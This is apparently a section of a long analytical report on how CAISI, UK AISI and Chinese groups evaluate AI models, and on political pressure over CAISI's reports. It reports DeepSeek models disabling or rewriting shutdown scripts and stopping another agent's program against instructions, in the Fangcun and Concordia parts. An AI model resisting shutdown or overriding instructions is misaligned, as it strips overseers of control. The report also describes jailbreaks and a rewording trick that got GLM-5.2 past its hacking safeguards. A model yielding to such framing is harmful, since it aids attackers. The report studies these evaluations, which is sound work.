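| Overall score | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

The overall score comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has one level of capability, θ, and each task has one level of difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task is

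p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its capability (θ) equals the task's difficulty (δ). The chance approaches 100% as capability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below. CAISI used software to find the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

A model's odds of solving a task, p ÷ (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference between their capabilities. This lets CAISI compare models that took different sets of tests, provided the sets overlap enough.

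CAISI then converted θ to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5 had 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times V4's odds. If the margins of error are independent, the gap is roughly 420 to 500 points and the ratio about 10 to 16. The tripling is rounded. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gave the scale as ten times the odds for every 400 points, which makes the ratio for a 460-point gap about 14.

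Twelve times the odds does not mean twelve times as many tasks solved.

| Type of task | V4's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hard for V4 | 10% | 58% |
| Medium | 50% | 93% |
| Easy for V4 | 90% | 99% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of these three types, V4 would score 50% and GPT-5.5 would score 83%. Those totals would put GPT-5.5's odds of success at only about five times V4's, because mixing easy and hard tasks hides part of the difference. CAISI's hacking results have the same pattern, since 71% against 32% is also an odds ratio of about five.

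The method uses a single number to describe a model's ability in every subject, which suits V4 badly. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points higher than V4, so it should have had about three times V4's odds of solving each task. But V4 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three maths contests and on FrontierScience, and much worse on hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning. The overall score averages these results, so it depends on how much weight CAISI gave each subject.

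### Two months behind or eight

CAISI expressed the gap in months by finding an American model about as capable as V4 and counting the time since its release. On CAISI's benchmarks, the match was GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's data. DeepSeek's researchers had made a more modest claim in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). They wrote that V4's reasoning fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months," and conceded that V4 was slightly worse than leading closed models as an agent. Someone who read only CAISI's report would think the developer and the government disagreed more than they did.

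CAISI's table contains evidence for both of its figures. Someone who looked only at science and maths would put V4 level with Opus 4.6. The eight-month lag comes mainly from three benchmarks, as Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, their newsletter on open models, point out. All three have complications:

| Benchmark | V4's gap to Opus 4.6 | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 14 points | CAISI ran V4 on only some of the 285 challenges and estimated the rest |
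| PortBench | 16 points | CAISI built it and keeps it private |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 17 points | CAISI's scoring differs from the official method |

CAISI's weighting also increased the influence of these benchmarks. It gave the five subjects equal weight, then split each subject's weight equally among its benchmarks. If it applied this rule to the nine tests that V4 took, the hacking and abstract reasoning tests each counted for a fifth of V4's score and PortBench for a tenth, making half in total, while the three maths contests shared a fifth. If each benchmark had equal weight, both groups would have counted for a third, and V4 would probably have scored higher. Neither rule is obviously correct, since a government worried about cyberattacks has good reason to give hacking more weight than school maths.

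Other measurements of the lag mostly fall between two and eight months. Brand and Lambert cite an index from Epoch AI, a research group, that also uses item response theory but draws on different benchmarks. On that index, open models have been three to seven months behind closed ones since R1. UK AISI found V4 comparable, on a set of narrow hacking tasks, to a model released five months earlier. CAISI's figure is at the high end of the range but not unreasonable.

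Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI and Epoch both use simple test set-ups. A developer trains its models to work with particular software for writing and running code, and a model may do worse without it. This could affect American models as much as Chinese ones, so it is unclear whether simple set-ups widen or narrow the gap. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

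Commentators also debated whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* took CAISI's chart to mean that it is, and contrasted this with an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, on which the gap has stayed about the same. CAISI itself described only the size of the gap, writing that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months. Two months later it matched GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which is a gap of six months.

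### How CAISI guarded against its own bias

CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. This is a valuable precaution against selective reporting, but an evaluator can still choose subjects in which it already expects a model to do badly. CAISI knew from its 2025 studies that Chinese models were weakest at hacking and software engineering, though a security agency would want to test these subjects whatever it expected to find.

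CAISI was less careful with one of its charts than with its overall score. The chart shows the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report beside a group from CAISI's own set, and the caption describes this group as those on which V4 "lags behind U.S. models." CAISI therefore picked those tests by their results. Someone who saw only the chart would not know that V4 matched GPT-5.5 on PUMaC, a maths contest.

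CAISI also checked that it was running V4 properly. It used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so its copy was unlikely to be damaged or badly configured. The check is weaker for the benchmarks that matter most to the result, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, which require a model to use tools over many steps within a fixed budget. GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, so a fault in how CAISI set up the tools or budget would not have changed that score.

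Private tests have an advantage because their answers are less likely to be in a model's training data. V4's poor results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions are not public, could mean that its scores on public tests are inflated by memorized answers. But V4 also did badly on the hacking challenges, which CAISI's July report describes as public, so memorization cannot be the whole explanation. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the private questions. CAISI could let another body, perhaps from a country with no leading AI company, inspect PortBench in confidence.

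### The finding that V4 was cheaper

CAISI reported that V4 cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In its announcement seven months earlier, the department had presented cost as another area where DeepSeek lagged. The new finding deserves some extra trust because it favors a Chinese competitor, which goes against CAISI's interest.

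GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model in the comparison, because CAISI excluded those that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. This rule favoured the American side by removing the expensive models that V4 would have beaten most easily on price. V4 still beat GPT-5.4 mini on most of the tests.

The comparison also leaves out money spent on failed attempts, because CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved. CAISI omitted PortBench because its method could not handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical trouble with GPT-5.4 mini. Relative cost also depends on the kind of work. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, compared with OpenAI's $0.75, but it charged about a fifth of OpenAI's price for input the system had already stored and 23% less for output. V4 is therefore likely to compare best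 on cost in long jobs that return to the same material many times, and the count of five out of seven may not hold for a particular business's tasks.

The reversal since 2025 is also less certain than it looks, because CAISI compared different models in its two reports and summarized the results differently. In September it reported an average over 13 benchmarks, and in May it reported a count and a range over seven. V4 may be much better value than V3.1 was, but the reports do not measure the improvement.

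### Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI's short December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking found that Moonshot's model was the most capable from China at the time of its release but behind leading American models, especially at hacking and software engineering. The report called the model "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. That description fits most of the scores but not those on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known software flaws, where Kimi solved 50.5% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 36.7%. Kimi slightly outscored GPT-5 on one of the maths contests.

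The rest of the report covered censorship and popularity. In Chinese, Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points CAISI checked for, compared with 7% in English. Users downloaded it a tenth as often as R1 in the first month. Readers worried about misuse would learn little from these results, because CAISI did not report whether the model, which anyone could download, would refuse to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

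### GLM-5.2 and the first biology results

In its 21-page report on GLM-5.2, published in July 2026, CAISI noted that Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. The report therefore gave the public information that the developer had not, and some of it was favourable. CAISI called GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time of its release. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against it, a great improvement on the DeepSeek models of 2025. CAISI's automated attacks eventually worked, sooner than they did against closed American models but later than against other open models.

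CAISI also tried to be fair to Z.ai by using a prompt that the company recommends for maths questions. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it. For the capability tests, CAISI turned off the American models' external filters so that refusals would not make them look less able. This avoided most of the problem in xAI's hacking comparison.

For the safeguard tests, CAISI turned the American models' filters back on and ran the Chinese models without any. This matches what users get from each product, but it does not compare the models alone. Some of the American models' advantage comes from filters that a business could add to GLM-5.2.

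Whether GLM-5.2 refused to help with hacking depended on how CAISI worded the request. CAISI wrote 30 requests with plainly malicious purposes, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical exercises in building attacks on a web browser's software, without the malicious wording. Someone who read only the first result would think the model well protected, even though a criminal who can describe his goal as a technical exercise would get past these safeguards without a jailbreak.

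GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI measured detail by counting the relevant keywords in each answer. This measure is more informative than the refusal counts Anthropic gave Congress, because a vague and harmless reply scores low. But CAISI stated that the test assesses "compliance and detail, not accuracy," so an answer with all the right terms but a procedure that would fail in the lab could score as high as a correct one. CAISI also did not say how many biology questions it asked, which it could have done without revealing any of them.

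CAISI's biology results for GLM-5.2 cover the model's safeguards, which matter less than its capabilities because it is an open-weight model. CAISI acknowledged that users who run GLM-5.2 themselves can remove its refusals, and that the tests show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. Without those refusals, the danger depends on whether the model's answers are correct, which CAISI did not test. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond, which includes biology, but a multiple-choice science exam is a poor measure of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

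## Political control over government evaluators

Suppose a government testing center finds that six out of ten American models and six out of ten Chinese models will help a user plan a cyberattack. If officials let it publish only the Chinese results, the published numbers will be accurate, but the public will think only Chinese models have the problem. Politicians can also influence an evaluator without changing a score. They can appoint a director who shares their views or dismiss one who doesn't. They can choose which models the center tests, keep its budget too small to test many, or make its staff report to someone with a stake in the results. Staff who have seen a director lose his job may also become cautious without anyone asking them to.

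In 2026 the Trump administration replaced a CAISI director days after he started, reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports, and began bringing its staff closer to the White House. No public evidence shows that anyone changed a test result.

### A director for four days

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April 2026. The White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post story quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Two people told the Post that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, and one of them said that some senior White House figures had not been briefed on his selection.

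*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder account from the Commerce Department. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. It chose Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

Anthropic was then in a dispute with the government. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security." Burns's background could still have been a conflict of interest, since CAISI tests the models of Anthropic and its competitors. But Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job, and blamed the dismissal on the Anthropic connection. Having worked at an AI company did not disqualify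 everyone, since Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

If the White House removed Burns because of its quarrel with his former employer, later directors have reason to worry about which companies the administration likes. No official has publicly said that the quarrel was the reason.

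### The June order to stop publishing

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office describes an order that directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." Under the order, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The government will therefore make something like a threshold determination for hacking, but the public may never see it.

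A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the executive order into effect. *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (Gil, 2026) summarizes the story and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and a White House spokeswoman told it only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. CAISI could apparently still test models and share its findings inside the government.

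Officials have little need to change an evaluator's findings if they can ignore them, and good test results did not give CAISI much say in decisions. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model in question days before it went offline. The outcome depended far more on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders than on CAISI's results.

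### Which reports stopped

Accounts of the June order differ on what it covered. Gil describes a pause in reports on CAISI's model reviews, many of which CAISI carries out with companies before release. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, refers to reports on the capabilities of leading models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, understood the order to cover all findings from tests of frontier models. None of them quotes the order.

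In July, CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 and its joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3. An Associated Press story from November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), states that the center "has stopped publishing its research." The July reports show that this is wrong if it means that all publication stopped in June.

CAISI's findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models may have disappeared as well. In a letter of 13 August to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited press reports that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer covered these topics. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study both. Khanna also asked why officials had blocked CAISI's model assessment reports, although he quoted the Kimi K3 report in the same letter. The two are consistent if the order covered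 only some models.

| Type of finding | Before the June order | After the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of Chinese models | Published in September and December 2025 and May 2026 | Published in July 2026 |
| Propaganda and censorship in Chinese models | Published for DeepSeek's 2025 models and Kimi K2 Thinking | Missing from the latest evaluations, according to Khanna |
| American models' scores, given for comparison | Published | Published in the GLM-5.2 report |
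| Reviews of American models before release | Shared with the public to some extent, according to Gil | No known public report, though testing continued |

CAISI most likely kept its reviews of unreleased American models private while it continued to publish on Chinese models. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models, so it probably has unpublished findings on American ones.

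The sources do not establish that anyone ordered different treatment for the two countries. Even before June, all the evaluations that CAISI published under the Action Plan were of Chinese models, so the order may have changed less than the headlines implied. Officials could also have stopped everything at first and then allowed exceptions. In his letter of 26 June, Budd praised CAISI's work on DeepSeek and asked that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible." Reports on Chinese models appeared the next month, but nothing shows that his letter was the reason.

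The earlier censorship results were embarrassing to China, so their absence is hard to explain if the administration simply wanted to embarrass China. Khanna does not say which evaluation first left them out, so the change could have come before June and had a different cause.

### Fall's resignation and the questions from Congress

Fall resigned after about three months, and his departure was confirmed on 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, noted that nobody had given a reason. Khanna's letter states in one place that Fall resigned and in another that, according to public reporting, the White House ousted him. The news coverage of his departure supports only the claim that he resigned.

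Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became CAISI's acting director, according to a Commerce spokesperson cited in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026). He still held both jobs in November. A part-time acting head probably has less time and less standing to argue with the White House than a permanent one.

The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, though Budd had written in June. On 4 August, five Democratic senators complained about opaque standards for judging whether a frontier model threatens national security, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. Khanna wrote nine days later and asked for answers by 1 September. He and Budd defended CAISI's right to publish mainly by pointing to its work on Chinese models. Such pressure could bring back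 the censorship findings and still leave the public with no reports on American models.

### The unpublished testing framework

The administration finalized its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government first responded with 132 pages in which officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The unredacted text showed that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

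The two sides reached an agreement in September, but Cairncross's office later wrote that the government would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October, two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

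Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether a model that the government clears has met a fixed standard or whether its developer negotiated a favorable one. They also cannot criticize the rules themselves, as AI Lab Watch criticized xAI's published threshold. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret criteria were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse." She is suing the government, so her strong language is unsurprising, but favoritism would be hard to detect under secret rules regardless of her stake in the case.

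### The new name and the move towards the White House

By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. The Biden administration had created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Trump's officials had first renamed it in June 2025. The names reflect what each president wanted the center to stand for, though renaming it doesn't in itself change its tests.

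The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information. About six months earlier, around the time of Burns's dismissal, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center.

On 8 November the Associated Press cited two former government officials who said that the White House connection had already begun, with CAISI officials recently asked to report informally to one of its offices. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The two stories may describe the same change at different stages.

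An informal reporting line is harder to check than a formal one, because it may leave no record of who asked for what. Transformer points out that no law sets out CAISI's responsibilities, so officials can reorganize it without going to Congress, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. If the October plan goes ahead, three of CAISI's senior officials will answer to Cairncross, who helped stop its reports and whose office withheld the framework documents. Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, but nobody has yet produced an example.

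### Money and access to the president

Some people argue that moving CAISI closer to Trump could give it more prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. The Mythos affair supports their argument, because CAISI had apparently tested the model but people with better access to the president made the decision.

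The center needs money. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the center's funding to $20 million and write its role into law. A separate draft bill would authorize $100 million.

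A small budget gives more power to whoever sets the priorities, because staff who can afford only a few large evaluations a year must leave many models untested. More money would help, but if it depended on the president's goodwill, the staff would have a new reason to avoid findings he disliked. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* reports that in October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked for more money and expertise for CAISI, as well as testing by the national laboratories and qualified outsiders. This approach would be safer than more funding alone because officials would find it harder to silence several testers than one.

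### Partner to American developers, judge of Chinese ones

CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with it since the Biden years, and xAI, Google and Microsoft later reached agreements with it. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the description of the three later agreements from its website without explanation. Transformer does not report that the agreements ended, but the public lost an official account of them. No law requires a developer to take part or to act on CAISI's findings.

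An American company that dislikes a public report can stop sharing its unreleased models with CAISI. DeepSeek and Moonshot can't withhold models whose weights are already public. CAISI therefore has more to lose by criticizing American companies, even if no politician interferes.

Its supporters tend to want it to play both roles. Budd's letter calls its staff a "trusted resource" for America's leading AI companies and praises its reports for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms." When the center got its second name, Lutnick promised that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation." Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety. Such a move might reduce the commercial conflict, but the War and State departments are at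 least as involved in the rivalry with China.

One body could do both jobs credibly if it gave the same tests to both countries' models and published both sets of results. The GLM-5.2 report did this in part, since it included American models, but only for comparison with a Chinese one. The public cannot read the reviews that matter most to it, which are those of new American models that may be dangerous.

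The government doesn't always favor American companies, however. It punished Anthropic over the Pentagon dispute even though, as Axios reported, the NSA was using the company's Mythos Preview model. An administration might want lenient findings about a company it likes and harsh ones about a company it is fighting. Readers of a future CAISI report on an American model would need to know how the model's developer was getting along with the White House at the time.

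### The national security case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. The Journal's sources linked the June order to concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed report on the software an unreleased model can break into might help attackers find vulnerable targets. Developers could also train their models to pass any test whose questions they had seen. Even Budd, who asked for CAISI to keep publishing, called the NSA's expertise critical.

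Secrecy could also explain the difference between the two countries, even if there were no favoritism. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and look for its weaknesses, so a government report on it reveals fairly little. A report on an American model that only its developer and a few partners can use might reveal a lot.

The argument for secrecy covers attack methods, test questions and perhaps the exact scores of unreleased models. It is much weaker for a short verdict published after release, such as whether the model crossed the government's threshold. It hardly applies to the framework's rules on who makes the decision and how a developer can appeal, if such rules exist. The government could publish those rules and keep the tests classified.

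### The British institute

UK AISI has more money and a larger staff, but its legal position is not obviously stronger. The table's British budget is an estimate based on the one-eighth comparison, and Transformer's figures give a similar or slightly larger sum.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million, plus a temporary loan | About $80 million |
| Staff | Fewer than a third as many as UK AISI | More than three times as many as CAISI |
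| Direct regulatory powers | None | None |
| Link to the head of government | Staff reportedly asked to report informally to a White House office | Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI |
| Vulnerabilities credited to it in the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several |

The British institute is also close to the country's political leadership. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. According to Transformer, the institute appears to have more influence across government than CAISI, contributing to regulation and working with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. It still publishes its findings, so an evaluator can do so while working near a head of government and under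 an interim director.

The system cards are useful because they make a government's findings about American models public. But OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the cards and could decide what to include. CAISI's absence from the cards could mean that it found nothing new, that the companies left out its findings, or that officials kept those findings secret. UK AISI also publishes under its own name, as it did on DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, so readers have a source that the developer has not edited.

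Many of the models that the UK AI Security Institute most wants to examine belong to American companies, which can refuse to share them before release. The institute is also part of the British government, so a prime minister who disliked its reports could presumably stop them, much as the White House is said to have stopped those of CAISI, its American counterpart.

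## Where evaluators with different interests agree and disagree

One way to check for bias is to compare evaluators who want opposite results. If they report the same result, their interests are a poor explanation for it. Suppose the hypothetical rival developer and the developer-friendly evaluator from earlier both call a model dangerous. If evaluators' errors are independent, the probability of danger rises from 20% to 92%, compared with 49% when two rivals both call the model dangerous.

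Most of the increase comes from the friendly evaluator, because its warning goes against its own interest. Readers therefore need to know which result each evaluator wanted, and this is harder to tell for Chinese models than it seems.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so outsiders could not repeat the work on their own machines.

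The main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model is given a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each milestone toward full control of the target. The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

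| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Attacks that gained full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the most capable |

Shen (2026) reports the exact ExploitBench scores in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* and notes that the American models are unnamed. Without the names, nobody can check the average of 76.2% or tell whether the public could use those models.

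The two institutes put 95% confidence intervals on their charts. A rough calculation that treats each of the 41 tasks as pass or fail gives Kimi K3 a range of about 20% to 47%. The American average is far outside that range, so Kimi K3 was almost certainly behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, which is inside the range, so Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain on this test, though Kimi K3 also got six steps further in the network attack. The count of complete network attacks is weaker evidence because there were so few attempts. By Fisher's exact test, one success in ten differs significantly from seven in ten (p = 0.02) but not from six in ten (p = 0.06).

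The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability has a wider interval than those of the other models. This estimate comes from ExploitBench alone, because the way the institutes had to host the model limited them to a few tests.

The institutes turned off the external safeguards on the American models, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison therefore mainly measures capability. Kimi K3 was behind the American models, but it completed one attack, which led the institutes to conclude that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in.

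The July scores may also overstate the hacking ability of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October the company said it had reduced that ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

### How much a second government adds

Two governments signed the joint report, but it contains only one set of results. The British institute supplied the network attack test and CAISI supplied the method of combining scores, so a flaw in either would have led both governments to publish the same mistake. Neither government had a reason to hope that a Chinese model would do well, and the British institute needs the goodwill of American developers to test their models early.

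The second signature does protect against tampering, because an American official who wanted to change a number would have had to persuade the British too. This protection had some value in July 2026, a month after the White House reportedly told CAISI to pause some of its reports.

Separate tests are better for catching mistakes, and CAISI and UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro separately. CAISI put it about eight months behind the American frontier across five subjects. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it five months behind on short hacking tasks. But on The Last Ones, a long task, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it was new. The British result on long tasks is therefore close to CAISI's.

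Task difficulty may explain part of the remaining gap. Of UK AISI's 70 short tasks, 43 were at the two easiest of its four levels, while CAISI built its hacking benchmark from 285 difficult challenges. But difficulty probably doesn't explain all of the gap, because UK AISI found that GLM-5.2's four-month lag was about the same at every level. UK AISI also warned that its set-up probably underestimated open-weight models slightly.

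The two institutes' cost figures differ even more, but both can be right because the institutes compared V4 with different American models. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model, and found V4 between 53% cheaper and 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. UK AISI compared it with Claude Opus 4.5, a large, expensive model, and found that V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus $12.50, about 45 times as much.

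### Fangcun AI

In October 2026, Fangcun AI ran DeepSeek's latest model, V4.1 Flash-1017, through 34 evaluations of how it behaves as an agent. Fangcun AI is based in Beijing, calls itself an independent third party, and says its core members come from Tsinghua University. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026) describes an 87-page report.

DeepSeek's new model did better than earlier V4 versions in tests involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools, and it was less inclined to hide its actions, according to InternetUA's *Недоліки відкритості. Дослідники виявили проблеми з безпекою нової моделі DeepSeek* (2026). But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. It did so in about 2% when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. During one long task, it stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite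 instructions not to interfere.

Fangcun said that DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing or special access, as AsiaOne reported. Fangcun used the same public interface as any customer. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest but does not show who paid for the work.

From public information, Fangcun's relation to the Chinese state appears to be indirect. Tsinghua is the hub of CnAISDA, the network of institutions that serves as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Having worked or studied there does not make someone a government evaluator. Still, a Beijing group would probably find it harder than a London group to publish a harsh report on a national champion.

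### An evaluation that DeepSeek paid for

In November 2026 Concordia AI, another Beijing organization, published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek had commissioned. The report covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. Until then, mostly American companies had commissioned outside audits of this kind, according to the Taiwanese news report *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (范, 2026).

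Concordia wrote that it designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, that DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and that the two had agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These terms remove some of the pressure on Concordia, but not the hope of being hired again. DeepSeek also chose the evaluator and the model. If 0813 is a release date, as 1017 is for the Flash model, the public waited more than three months for the report.

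Some of its findings were bad for the client. V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without extra guardrails and in 12% with them. Jailbreak attacks that adapt to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points. The model also beat human baselines on some biology tests and could make laboratory work with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to troubleshoot.

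Other findings favored DeepSeek. Concordia found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas, and that its safety had improved substantially since the April version. With guardrails on, it was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models tested.

Concordia and CAISI agree that DeepSeek is behind on dangerous capabilities such as hacking, but that finding suits both sides. American officials can use it to say that America leads, and DeepSeek can use it to say that its model is less dangerous. The evaluators' agreement on jailbreaks is much better evidence, because CAISI might have wanted to find weak safeguards, while Concordia's client had good reason to hope for strong ones.

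### Chinese tests of American models

Both Chinese reports include American models for comparison. Concordia tested OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, and Fangcun tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. CAISI does roughly the reverse, putting American models beside a Chinese one. No Chinese state body is known to have published a report devoted to the dangers of an American model.

The Chinese bodies closest to the state test mainly for things other than frontier risks. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) as a think tank inside the industry ministry, and Shanghai AI Lab as a government-backed research institution. According to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, CAICT has said that foreign evaluations emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply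 with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT has released security results for 15 open-source coding models, all from Chinese companies.

Shanghai AI Lab is a partial exception. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), published by the lab, covers hacking, manipulation, deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes human control. AI Safety in China reports that the lab's director also chairs the national working group on AI safety standards, and that one of his deputies comes from CAICT. These institutions may end up testing models against rules they helped write.

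Chinese commentators make the same complaint about American evaluators that Americans make about Chinese ones. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on a Tsinghua website, Dong accepts that frontier models pose real biological and hacking risks. But she argues that when talk of risk also serves to shut out a competitor, it is hard to tell the two purposes apart. She is right that this makes motives hard to judge, which is a good reason to look at the tests themselves.

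### Academic and nonprofit tests

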